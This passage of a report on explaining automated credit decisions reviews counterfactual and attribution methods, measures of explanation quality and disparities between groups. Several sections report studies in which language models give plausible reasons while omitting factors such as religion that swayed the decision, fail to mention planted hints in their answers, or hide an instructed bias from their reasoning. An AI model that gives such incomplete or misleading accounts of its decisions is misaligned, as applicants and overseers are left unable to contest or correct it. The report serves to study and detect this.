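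Freiesleben and his co-authors prove similar results for two other methods. LIME runs the model on slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. It might show that requesting a larger loan raised the chance of approval, which looks absurd. Anchors looks for a rule under which the decision almost never changes, such as one that refuses anyone with a certain combination of debts and income. A conflict between its output and a correct intuition again proves only that an error exists somewhere near the applicant's case.

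This core argument is sound, but its importance depends on what the applicant has to prove. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people contest a decision and obtain human intervention without first proving that it was wrong, so the lower standard seems more appropriate. An error close to the applicant's case is a fairly good reason for an employee to look at the file. According to the German paper, such errors can be a starting point but are a very weak signal, because most models make errors somewhere.

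It proposes three better kinds of evidence: wrong data about the applicant, relevant facts the model didn't consider, and conflicting predictions from equally good models. Two of these depend on explanations more than the paper's title suggests.

An applicant who challenges a decision because it used wrong data must show that the correct value would have changed it. The paper proposes letting applicants test this by running the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. But if one of those inputs reverses the decision, the result is a counterfactual that the applicant has chosen. The paper's argument is therefore stronger against relying on whichever counterfactual the bank selects than against counterfactuals in general.

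People can also learn from an explanation which missing facts to supply. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a vegan patient, with the explanation that the risk would not have been high if the patient were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron often causes fatigue. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual pattern probably doesn't apply. The counterfactual doesn't prove the prediction wrong, but it gives the patient a reason to mention the thalassaemia.

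The evidence from conflicting models has a weakness similar to the one the paper finds in explanations. Suppose a bank trains 100 equally good models, of which 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve them. One of the two answers must be wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of deciding this case wrongly. This is a strong argument for giving the case to a human, but it doesn't show that refusing the applicant would be wrong, since the 70 models may be correct.

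The paper excludes discrimination cases, where one counterfactual ("you would have got an interview if you were white") can be enough to contest a decision. It barely discusses Shapley values, though its authors expect the same conclusion to apply. It also assumes that the bank wants the right answer as much as the applicant does, which is often untrue. An organisation can also manipulate explanations to hide what its model relies on.

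### When a language model writes the reasons

A bank can use an ordinary scoring model to make the decision and a language model only to put the attribution into words. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in this way, using German credit data. The letter gives the applicant's risk as 70%, against a limit of 25%, and names the length of the loan as the strongest factor. It adds that the applicant's credit history helped, and suggests a loan of about 18 months. Every value, direction and rank in the letter matches the attribution. But the letter is no more reliable than that attribution, and still depends on the reference profile. Attribution scores alone also can't show whether 18 months would have been short enough for the loan to be approved.

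The problem is harder when the language model makes the decision itself, because its stated reasons are more text from the same model, with no formula to compare them against. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the decision, and unsound if it cites a factor that didn't.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues looked for incomplete explanations from seven language models that decided on job candidates, loans and university admissions. They produced pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as a name or a sentence about religion, and compared the decisions. They reported a factor if it changed approval rates significantly and the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where the two decisions differed.

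Every model had at least one such factor, with effects of about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it refused one, citing too high a debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would look reasonable to an applicant who saw only that one.

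In these tests, the unstated effects of gender all favoured women, and those of race or ethnicity all favoured minorities. The loan and admissions applications were synthetic, and changing a name may have altered more than the characteristic being tested. The models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. The study is still good evidence that a model can give a sensible reason for a decision while leaving out something else that affected the outcome.

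Another test plants a hint in an exam question and checks whether a model that changes its answer mentions the hint. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to twelve open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so some newer models mention the hint much more often, though the measured rates also depend on how researchers classify the responses.

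In Young's study, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts that the models produced before answering, but in only 28.6% of the answers. This is the study's more important finding for refusal letters, because an organisation would normally send the applicant something like the answer. If it kept the reasoning text, it might have a better account of the decision on file than the one it sent.

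The evidence on unsound explanations is more limited. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested small open models on quiz questions, where the "candidates" were mostly items such as films, each with a short profile. When a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate was that its profile lacked a certain fact, Rastogi added a sentence supplying the fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but it had no clear effect in a second group. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the fact. A lender would probably use a much stronger model, but a similar error could still appear in a rejection letter, for example if it cited a document as missing when the applicant had sent it.

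There is also evidence in favour of these explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of one answer helps other models, on average, predict what it will do in related cases. About 7% of explanations from leading models misled every predictor, compared with about 15% from small ones. The average result is encouraging for developers, but if the 7% rate carried over to a bank that sends 10,000 refusals a year, 700 people would get a seriously misleading letter, and neither they nor the bank would know which letters those were.

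### Simpler models, fixed groups and reruns

One response to this problem is to use a model that needs no post-hoc explanation. A traditional credit scorecard, as Sudjianto and Burakov describe it, sorts each characteristic into categories and gives each category a fixed number of points. The bank can show the applicant every line of the calculation without having to estimate what the model did.

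The drawback is that each category counts the same for everyone. An applicant who uses 85% of their available credit loses the same number of points whether their file is clean and goes back fifteen years or goes back two years and shows recent late payments. A simple model also doesn't solve the problem of the reference group. The income and address formula is very simple, yet it still has two main reasons, depending on the reference group. The bank can avoid this problem by printing the whole calculation when there are only two inputs, but with twenty it has to select reasons again.

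US rules let the lender choose the reference group, but a regulator could prescribe it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues for a group near the approval threshold, because the letter should explain why the bank refused the applicant rather than approving them. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published example uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input.

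The argument for the threshold is convincing as an account of what a refusal letter explains, but less so as a way of helping applicants improve, which the paper also claims. In the income and address example, the threshold comparison makes the address the main reason, which the applicant can change only by waiting. The simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov also shows that "near the threshold" still leaves room for choice, so a rule would have to define the group quite precisely. Even without such a rule, a bank could fix its group in advance and name it in every letter. This would cost almost nothing and stop the bank from choosing the group case by case.

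The most widely useful way to check the stated reasons is to change the inputs. If a letter gives low income as the reason for a refusal, the bank can rerun the application with a higher income and see whether the decision changes. If the letter doesn't mention religion, the bank can change the applicant's religion and check that the decision stays the same. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that mentions a factor if, and only if, changing that factor changes the decision. The test doesn't require access to a model's internals, so it works for both scorecards and language models.

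Arcuschin and colleagues checked their version of the test by instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants. In 40 cases they also told the model to keep this out of its reasoning, and the test detected the hidden bias in 34. In another 40 cases the model stated the bias openly, and the test correctly found no hidden bias.

Reruns can also only reveal influences that somebody thought to test, and changing one fact at a time will miss a penalty that either of two facts would trigger on its own. Applicants can't do reruns themselves unless the organisation lets them. Huang and Grote propose giving each person a limited number of queries, because unlimited ones could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. They would also provide case workers to help people decide what to ask, which would cost far more than the queries. The bank needs neither query limits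 nor case workers, and can run the obvious tests before it sends the letter.

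## How can the quality of an explanation be measured?

Changing a fact cited in a refusal letter and rerunning the application shows whether that fact mattered. But a bank that sends 10,000 refusals a year, or a regulator comparing several banks, needs figures for whole batches of letters. Researchers have proposed many metrics for this. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) identifies 362 relevant publications and sorts their metrics into 41 groups, but finds no standard way of using them. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field has no common definition of a "good" explanation and that most work relies on researchers' intuition.

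The lack of a general definition matters less once someone has chosen a purpose. If the purpose is to correct wrong data, for example, an explanation is good if its readers find the wrong data. Most measures in use are less direct. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) separates computer-centred measures, which involve no users, from human-centred ones, which require people to read the explanation. Computer-centred measures are practical to run on every letter, but a letter that helps nobody can still score well on them.

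### Measures without readers

Fidelity is the share of cases similar to the applicant's in which the explanation and the model agree. To measure it, an evaluator restates the explanation as a rule, makes slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, and calculates how often the rule and the model give the same answer.

Suppose the bank in the loan example says that it refuses people with two or more missed payments, and this rule is tested on nine copies of the applicant, with one, two or three missed payments and card debt of €8,000, €10,000 or €12,000. The rule predicts all nine decisions, so its fidelity is 100%. Adding debts of €4,000, €6,000 and €14,000 makes eighteen copies, and the rule gets three of them wrong. The bank would lend to someone with two missed payments and only €4,000 or €6,000 of debt, and it would refuse someone with one missed payment and €14,000. Fidelity falls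 to 15 out of 18, or 83%, although neither the letter nor the model has changed. A fidelity figure therefore means little without a description of the cases tested. It also doesn't measure whether anyone can use the explanation. The fourteen-page annex, for example, had perfect fidelity because it contained the whole formula.

Stability is the degree to which similar cases get similar explanations. It can be measured by changing the data slightly and counting how often the main reason stays the same. For example, the bank could make four copies of the applicant's data, with debt raised or lowered by €500 or €1,000. If it compares the applicant with the average applicant, missed payments remain the main reason in all four copies, and stability is 100%. If it compares the applicant with people who only just passed, debt lowers the applicant's score by 20 points and missed payments lower it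 by 18, so reducing the debt by €500 reverses the order. The main reason then stays the same in two of the four copies, and stability is 50%. But the letter containing only "your score was below our minimum" is perfectly stable, because it never changes. Accurate explanations can also lower the stability score. If a bank refuses everyone with more than €10,000 of debt, people just above and just below that limit should get different explanations.

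Readability formulas estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs to understand a text. The best-known one, the Flesch–Kincaid formula, calculates an American school grade as 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59. A letter of 100 words, 150 syllables and five sentences scores 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59, or about 9.9, which is roughly tenth grade. The formula measures only the length of sentences and words, so a false statement doesn't change the score, and a short technical word such as "lien" counts as easy.

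A rerun test can also measure a batch of letters by the share of refusals that are reversed when the stated reason is changed. If a bank sends 200 letters that give low income as the main reason, and 140 of those applications succeed when it raises only the income, the share is 70%. The result depends heavily on the new value. Replacing our applicant's two missed payments with the average of 0.5 raises the applicant's score from 580 to 625 and reverses the refusal. Replacing them with 1.4, the average among people who only just passed, raises the score to 598, which is still too low to pass. A bank that wanted a high share could therefore make larger changes. The measure also misses any factor that influenced the decision but isn't mentioned in the letter.

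When letters contain a counterfactual, one measure of quality is the share of suggested changes that the recipients can make. If 30 letters suggest paying off some debt and 20 suggest staying longer in the same job, a strict assessor would count only the first 30 as achievable, or 60%. But assessors have to decide which changes count as achievable, and paying off €4,000 can take one borrower a month and another five years. This measure would also give a low score to the explanation that revealed discrimination against the Finnish borrower.

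### Tests with readers

The most direct way to find out whether people can use an explanation is to give it to them and set them a task.

The easiest task is recall. The tester takes the letter away, asks readers why the bank refused the loan, and counts the answers that name the right factors. If 70 out of 100 readers mention missed payments, recall is 70%. This tests whether readers remember the main message, but a reader can repeat "delinquent credit obligations" without knowing what the phrase means.

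Predicting a new decision is harder. The tester describes another applicant, with nine years in the job, one missed payment and €13,000 of card debt, and asks whether the bank would lend. According to the letter recommended earlier in the report, one missed payment and €10,000 of debt would give 610 points, and €4,000 of debt lowers the score by 20 points. A careful reader can work out that this applicant scores 595 and would be refused. Guessing is right half the time, so 60 correct answers out of 100 are only ten more than someone with no understanding would get. Prediction is a good test of whether someone understands the model, but a person can understand the model without being able to object to it.

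In the third task, readers look for an error planted in a record that they treat as their own. This comes closest to what the law is meant to make possible for an applicant with a false entry on file. The test also needs some correct records, because a reader who challenges everything will catch every error. If 80 out of 100 readers challenge the refusal with the false entry and 30 out of 100 challenge a sound one, the difference of 50 percentage points measures how well the letter helps readers tell the two apart. Testers can't ethically plant errors in real borrowers' files, so they use invented files, and readers have less at stake than they would in a real refusal.

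### An experiment with 8,860 people

The largest test of this kind on credit decisions comes from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults from an online panel and asked each to judge five credit decisions made by an algorithm. Participants imagined being the applicant, saw the applicant's true details, and either accepted or challenged the decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for each correct answer.

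An approval and one of the refusals were correct. The other three refusals were wrong for different reasons:

- The algorithm had used false data, namely a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have.
- It had relied on a single fact, a real debt collection account, and ignored favourable ones such as an income of £180,000.
- It had failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

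Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation throughout. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants, but didn't show how the algorithm used any of it. Another listed only the factors the algorithm considered, with their importance and direction. A third combined elements of these two, and the last added the exact decision rule. The table gives the percentage of participants who correctly challenged each wrong refusal, who judged all five decisions correctly, and who felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision.

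| Explanation | False data | Reliance on one fact | Relevant facts ignored | All five decisions | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 92 | 77 | 51 | 82 | 72 |
| Factors used and their importance | 94 | 71 | 40 | 79 | 78 |
| Combination | 95 | 71 | 36 | 78 | 76 |
| Combination plus the exact rule | 93 | 59 | 31 | 75 | 76 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were more confident but, on the whole, judged worse. They were also more likely to call the information sufficient; 62% did so with the plain list of data and 78% with the exact rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that readers who know the rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule is sensible. This is only a hypothesis, since they could not study people's reasons in depth in the experiment, but it fits the sharp drop in how well people judged when the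 rule was added.

A different test would have ranked the explanations differently. When asked which factor mattered most, 67% of people with the plain list answered correctly, against roughly 84% of the others. A bank that measured only this kind of comprehension would have dropped the plain list, even though its readers were best at spotting bad decisions. No group did well on the role of the algorithm, which Article 86 of the AI Act requires deployers to explain. The algorithm flagged risky applications for manual review, but only 46% of people with the plain list and about 34% of those with the exact rule picked that description.

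The results don't necessarily support telling people less. Every participant got some explanation, so the experiment can't show that explanations are useless. In the two cases about the algorithm's logic, a refusal counted as wrong if it conflicted with the researchers' own simplified prediction of who would miss a payment. But a participant could understand the rule and still think it fair to refuse someone with a recent debt collection account, whatever that person's income. Only the case with false data had an answer that participants could check, and in that case results for the four explanations differed by at most three points.

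That is the relevant case for our loan applicant, and over 90% of participants caught the error. This is probably an upper limit, because they had the true record on the screen beside the explanation, were warned about errors, and were paid for getting it right. A real applicant has to remember whether they paid a phone bill last March, and may not read that far. In another online experiment, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that many participants spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail.

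A bank can find out quite cheaply whether its letter is failing badly, because detecting a large difference takes far fewer people than the FCA sampled. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives 2,215 as the number of people needed per explanation to detect a difference of five percentage points. The number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so about 140 people per letter would be enough to detect a difference of 20 points.

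### Feeling informed

Asking recipients whether they understood the letter would be cheaper still, but psychologists have long known that the answers are unreliable. People believe they know how a bicycle or a zip works until someone asks them to explain it, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a model after reading explanations of it, yet predicted its decisions in new cases poorly.

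People may also like an explanation that does not improve their performance. According to *Features of Explainability* (2022), studies have found that people view counterfactual explanations positively, but the evidence that these explanations help is mixed. In an experiment with a simulated app for people with diabetes, participants given rule-based or example-based explanations were no better at predicting the correct insulin dose than the control group.

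Worse, an explanation can make people accept mistakes. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises a study by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 participants, in which people who saw explanations were more likely to follow the AI's recommendations, including wrong ones. People and the AI together still did better than the AI alone. But those participants were using the AI's advice to do a task. The same tendency is more harmful to a refused borrower, who has to decide whether to dispute a decision someone has already made.

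Explanations can also improve people's understanding without making them feel that they understand more. *Better Together?* (2024) cites earlier research in which dense explanations of a model's inner workings raised people's measured understanding but lowered their own estimate of it. A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), describes a similar result, except that people's estimates did not change significantly. *Better Together?* plausibly attributes such findings to people judging their understanding against the information in front of them, so that a long document makes them notice how much they haven't taken in. The survey also reports an experiment by Wang and Yin in which feature attributions and counterfactuals improved measured understanding. Explanations can therefore work, but readers' own reports are a poor way to find out which ones do. Those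 reports are more useful where the purpose of explaining is to respect the person, since how people feel about their treatment is then part of what should be measured.

### Scores tied to the law

Most of these measures were not designed with a statute in mind. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examines several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product safety and liability, and the plausibility checks that fiduciaries must carry out. It concludes that each legal basis requires explanations with different properties, and that current methods fall short of these requirements. It also finds no consensus on how to evaluate properties such as correctness, also called fidelity. This is a more basic problem than a low score, because a court can't hold a bank to a level of fidelity if experts disagree about how to calculate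 it.

One attempt to connect the two fields starts from "legal explanatory goals", the objectives that laws pursue by requiring explanations. It treats an explanation as a set of answers to questions, and compares methods by the questions they can answer. A letter could similarly be scored by how many of the applicant's questions it answers. The refused applicant at the start of this report had seven, from whether anyone had looked at the application to where to object. A letter that says "Your score was below our minimum" and notes that the assessment was automatic answers one. The longer letter that gave dates and figures answers five and lets the applicant check a sixth. The score shows which questions a letter addresses but not how well it answers them, since a letter could gain a point for saying that seven more years in the job would help.

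In *Artificial Intelligence Explainability Requirements of the AI Act*, Walke, Bennek and Winkler looked for metrics that could measure compliance with the Act. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten explanation methods from 0 to 1 under several of the Act's articles. A legal expert among them worked out which properties each article requires. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must be stable and short, and must not name irrelevant factors or omit relevant ones. It must also resist manipulation to some extent, but it need not cover the model's full rationale.

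They then rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property, using the research literature. ChatGPT produced first estimates, all of which they later changed. The properties fall into three categories: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Each category's score is a weighted average, with weights of 1 for mandatory properties, 0.75 for preferable ones and 0.5 for partly required ones. The overall score is the average of the three category scores.

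For Article 86, SHAP scores 5 out of 5 on both aspects of faithfulness (1.0), 4 on both stability and resistance to manipulation (0.8), and 3 on brevity (0.6). The average of these three scores is 0.8, the highest of the ten methods. Anchors, a rule-finding method, is second with 0.68.

Averaging lets Anchors make up for the lowest possible rating for stability with a perfect rating for brevity, even though Sovrano and colleagues themselves consider stability mandatory under Article 86. Anchors' search involves chance, so it can give a different rule each time. In law, exceeding one requirement doesn't excuse breaching another, so a minimum for each mandatory property would fit the Act better than an average. Sovrano and colleagues checked that moderate changes to the legal weights don't affect the rankings, but they didn't do the same for the ratings from 1 to 5, which seem more doubtful.

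The framework also scores explanation methods rather than the letters sent to customers. It deliberately leaves out how an organisation presents the result, so SHAP gets 0.8 whether the bank writes "your card debt" or "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The scores can help an engineer choose a method, but Sovrano and colleagues say the scores don't prove compliance. One of their legal points does support testing explanations with readers. The law often addresses an average patient or customer, so an explanation need not suit each recipient, and a panel of ordinary people is a fair stand-in for the intended readers.

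### When a measure becomes a target

Suppose a regulator requires every refusal letter to have a readability grade of 6 or lower. A bank drafts the sentence "You missed two payments, on your phone bill in March and on your credit card in January." Its 17 words and 22 syllables give it a grade of 6.3, slightly above the limit. The bank shortens it to "You missed two payments." This lowers the grade to 0.7, but the applicant can no longer see that the entry for March is false.

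A readability grade can become misleading without anyone being dishonest. When people write letters without thinking about the formula, short words and sentences probably do tend to go with clarity, so the grade is a reasonable proxy. Once a bank edits its letters to lower the grade, it will use whichever edits lower it with the least effort, and deleting facts takes less effort than explaining them. A measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, which economists call Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. The other proxies have the same problem. A bank can raise fidelity by testing a narrower range of cases, stability by being vague, and the share of achievable changes by suggesting easy ones that wouldn't have changed the decision.

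One defence is to pair each measure with another that gets worse when someone games the first. The table does this for the six purposes described earlier.

| Purpose | Main measure | Measure that exposes gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Share of readers who correctly predict new decisions | The same share for applicants close to the threshold |
| Correcting wrong data | Share who find a planted false entry | Share who challenge a correct record |
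| Contesting the decision | Share who challenge a refusal based on a bad rule | Share who challenge a sound refusal |
| Changing future chances | Share of suggested changes that people can make | Share approved after making the change |
| Exposing discrimination | Share of decisions that flip when only a protected characteristic changes | Approval rates by group |
| Respect for the person | Recipients' own view of how the bank treated them | Share of refusals that flip when the stated reason changes |

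A bank that told every reader to challenge everything would score very well on planted errors but very badly on correct records. A polite letter with invented reasons might please its recipients but would fail the rerun. The bank should have to reach a minimum on both measures, because an average would let it trade one for the other, as Anchors does with brevity and stability.

Tests with readers are harder to game than readability formulas, but they can still be gamed. If the planted error is always a missed payment, banks will learn to print missed payments in bold and neglect everything else. The tester therefore has to vary the errors and keep the next set secret. A letter at grade 16 almost certainly needs rewriting, so readability scores can still serve as a warning sign, as long as nobody is rewarded for lowering a score from 6.3 to 0.7.

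Real errors are harder for a bank to prepare for than planted ones. Suppose the bank checks 500 randomly chosen refusals against the original records and finds false entries in 15 of them, or 3%. Then about 300 of every 10,000 refusals probably contain a false entry. If the bank issued 10,000 refusals in a year and applicants reported 30 of these errors, the letters and the complaints procedure together uncovered about one in ten. A low share could be due to either the letters or the complaints procedure, and the 300 include errors too small to have changed the decision. But the share would fall if the bank wrote vague letters or hid the address for complaints.

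## Do all groups get equally good explanations?

A good average can hide much worse explanations for one group. Suppose a bank refuses 900 applicants under 60 and 100 applicants over 60, and its explanations agree with the model in 95% of test cases for the younger group but only 70% for the older one. Fidelity across all 1,000 explanations is still 92.5%. The gap of 25 percentage points is an explanation disparity, meaning a systematic difference in explanation quality between groups.

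Some groups can get worse explanations than others even when the decisions are fair. A bank might refuse two applicants with the same record, one Christian and one Muslim, and tell the first which payments they missed but the second only that their score was too low. If both files contained the same false entry, only the first applicant could find it from the explanation. Conversely, a bank could demand a higher score from Muslims and still send everyone an equally clear letter.

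### What equality could mean

In the simplest sense, explanations are equal if two people with the same record get letters that differ only in the name. A bank can check this without judging whether the letters are any good, so a useless explanation such as "Your score was below our minimum" passes if everyone gets it. Identical letters can also serve people unequally, for instance if one recipient barely reads the language.

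Under a standard of equal measured quality, the texts can differ as long as each group's letters have, for example, the same average fidelity. A bank can then compare groups whose members have different records, but the reliability of the comparison depends on how well the measure captures the quality of the explanations.

Giving all groups an equal ability to act on an explanation comes closest to the purpose of explanation duties. If 80% of one group and 50% of another find a false entry planted in the same letter, the letter serves them unequally, however accurately it describes the model's decision. Part of the inequality in people's ability to act is beyond the bank's control, because someone who can save less will take longer to pay off a debt however the letter is worded.

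### Unequal fidelity in scoring models

Two papers published in May 2022 looked for disparities between groups in the explanations of ordinary prediction models. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied four explanation methods to two types of model, using data on incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Giving neglected groups more weight when fitting the explanations reduced the gaps in some settings but didn't eliminate them.

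They also proved that unequal fidelity makes an explanation misleading about discrimination. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and a simple rule meant to imitate it approves 60% of men and 55% of women. The rule's average error is zero for men and 15 percentage points for women, so anyone who judged the model by the rule would see a gap of 5 points instead of 20. The error in the apparent gap always equals the difference between the two groups' average errors.

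Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested six explanation methods on three datasets, including German credit data, and measured several aspects of quality. Most of the 162 combinations showed no statistically significant difference between two groups, but 30 (18.5%) did. Chance alone would produce about eight at a 5% threshold, so some of the disparities are probably real. In one of the two tests of fidelity, most of the significant differences involved neural networks rather than simpler models.

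Eleven of the 30 differences were in the number of factors the explanations named. Dai and colleagues don't regard this as a fault in itself, because a model may use more factors for one group than for another. Forcing the explanations to the same length would then make some of them less accurate.

### One condition behind many measures

Researchers have since proposed many more measures of explanation disparity. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, surveyed over 300 publications and argued that the existing measures all approximate one condition:

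P(explanation | relevant facts, group A) = P(explanation | relevant facts, group B)

In words, among people with the same relevant facts, the mix of explanations should be the same in every group. They also list five requirements for a fair system:

- It applies the same criteria to similar people from different groups.
- An explanation stays the same if only the person's protected characteristic changes.
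- Explanations don't differ systematically between groups overall.
- Acting on an explanation doesn't cost one group more than another.
- All groups are equally able to understand, contest and act on their explanations.

According to Popoola and Sheppard, no existing metric captures the last requirement. The planted-error test would come close if testers reported its results separately for each group.

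The condition helps show what the measures have in common, but it depends heavily on which facts count as relevant. Older applicants have usually had more time to build up years in a job. If years in the job are relevant, a bank compares a 25-year-old only with people who have worked equally long. If they are a stand-in for age, the bank has to ignore them when choosing people to compare, and may find a disparity that the first comparison did not show. The condition also sets no minimum quality, so a bank can satisfy it by sending everyone the same uninformative sentence.

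Popoola and Sheppard use the term "explanation fairness" for faults in the model as well as faults in its explanations. In their main example, two applicants who differ only in their group both get a loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and gives more weight to the other's income. This is a good reason to look beyond outcomes, but a letter that accurately reported those unequal weights would still be a good explanation. The fault would be in the model, and making the two applicants' letters match would only hide it.

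### Four hundred pairs of explanations

Veldanda asked whether language models justify the same decision differently for different people. The study used 80 templates, 20 each for hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each template described a person and stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it. Every template came in two versions that differed only in a demographic signal, such as the person's name. The versions contrasted gender in 21 templates, race in 29, age in 15, religion in 8 and a combination of characteristics in 7. Five models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 32B, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B) explained both versions of every template, producing 400 pairs of explanations.

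Veldanda compared the explanations on five dimensions using eight automatic measures, two of them new. The hedging score adds up the uncertain phrases in a text and divides by its length:

hedging score = sum of (weight × number of uses) ÷ number of words

Phrases such as "unclear" have a weight of 3, words such as "might" 2, and words such as "usually" 1. A 100-word explanation with one "unclear" and one "might" scores (3 + 2) ÷ 100 = 0.05.

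The contrast score, which Veldanda calls the Explanation Faithfulness Proxy, is meant to show whether an explanation depends on the decision. The same model also has to justify the opposite decision about the same person. A program turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction:

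contrast score = 1 − cosine(explanation, explanation of the opposite decision)

If the cosine similarity is 0.9 for one person and 0.8 for the other, their contrast scores are 0.1 and 0.2, and the disparity is 0.1. A low contrast score suggests a stock text that would fit either decision. Veldanda treats the measure as a rough signal, because equally generic explanations for both people would also produce a low disparity.

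The table shows how much the two explanations in a pair differed, regardless of which person scored higher. The effect size is the mean difference divided by its standard deviation.

| Dimension | Measure | Median difference | Mean difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Words | 13.5 | 29.9 | 0.46 |
| Length | Distinct reasons | 2.0 | 3.7 | 0.77 |
| Tone | Sentiment, from −1 to +1 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
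| Hedging | Hedging score | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.81 |
| Link to decision | Contrast score | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Vocabulary | School grade | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.86 |
| Vocabulary | Variety of words | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Vocabulary | Share of specialist terms | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.77 |

All eight differences were statistically significant, with p-values below 10⁻⁶². Veldanda describes the effects on hedging and school grade as large, which by convention means an effect size above 0.8. The results varied a lot between models. The two explanations in a pair differed by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 and 12.6 for Llama. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other.

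The direction of the differences was less consistent. Women got explanations 17.3 words longer than men's on average, with 1.25 more reasons. Muslims got 1.55 fewer reasons than Christians, and their explanations were about half a school grade harder to read. None of the differences by race or age was significant.

Veldanda then tried two instructions on Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. One was to ignore personal characteristics, and the other was to give equally detailed and respectful explanations regardless of who the person was. Both reduced the disparity in contrast scores by 78–95%, possibly just by making every explanation more generic. The number of reasons GPT-OSS gave also became slightly more even. Neither instruction significantly changed the differences in word count, tone, hedging or vocabulary. Veldanda suggests that models learn these habits in training and that instructions can't remove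 them.

### What the 400 pairs can't establish

The p-values come from a test of whether the absolute differences are greater than zero. An absolute difference can't be negative, and it is zero only if both texts get the same score. Two explanations of 96 and 103 words therefore count as evidence of disparity, whoever got the longer one. Explanations for two White men with different names would almost certainly also show a significant difference on this test.

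The effect sizes have the same flaw. Suppose neither group does better on average, and the signed differences (one person's score minus the other's) follow a bell curve centred on zero. The absolute differences then have a mean of about 0.8 times the curve's standard deviation, and a standard deviation of about 0.6 times it. Dividing that mean by that standard deviation gives an effect size of about 1.3, even though there is no disparity. All eight of Veldanda's effect sizes are below that, so the label "large" is meaningless here, though the groups may still have been treated unequally. The hedging difference of about 0.01 amounts to one extra "usually" in 100 words. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) had already shown, for model accuracy, that noise inflates several common summaries of group differences, including the largest absolute difference.

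Signed differences are better evidence, because random variation tends to cancel out. Veldanda reports 25 of them, five measures for each of five group comparisons, and marks four as significant at the 5% level, where chance would produce about one. But two of the four probably overlap, because they compare the number of words and the number of reasons in the same explanations for women and men, and longer texts tend to contain more reasons. The p-value for the reasons given to Muslims is 0.032, while a strict correction for 25 tests would require 0.002.

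The pairs aren't independent either. The 40 pairs about religion come from only eight templates, each used with five models. If something in one template makes the Christian version longer, it may do so in all five models and be counted five times. If each template counted once, all eight would have to differ in the same direction to reach the 5% significance level in the kind of test Veldanda used.

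Qwen3's very short texts may be due to a token limit rather than the names. Veldanda limited each reply to 512 tokens (pieces of words) and removed any reasoning before measuring the rest. If the reasoning used most of the tokens, few were left for the explanation. This is a guess, but Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found that some models used all their tokens on reasoning and gave no answer. These failures were no more common for one group of patients than for another.

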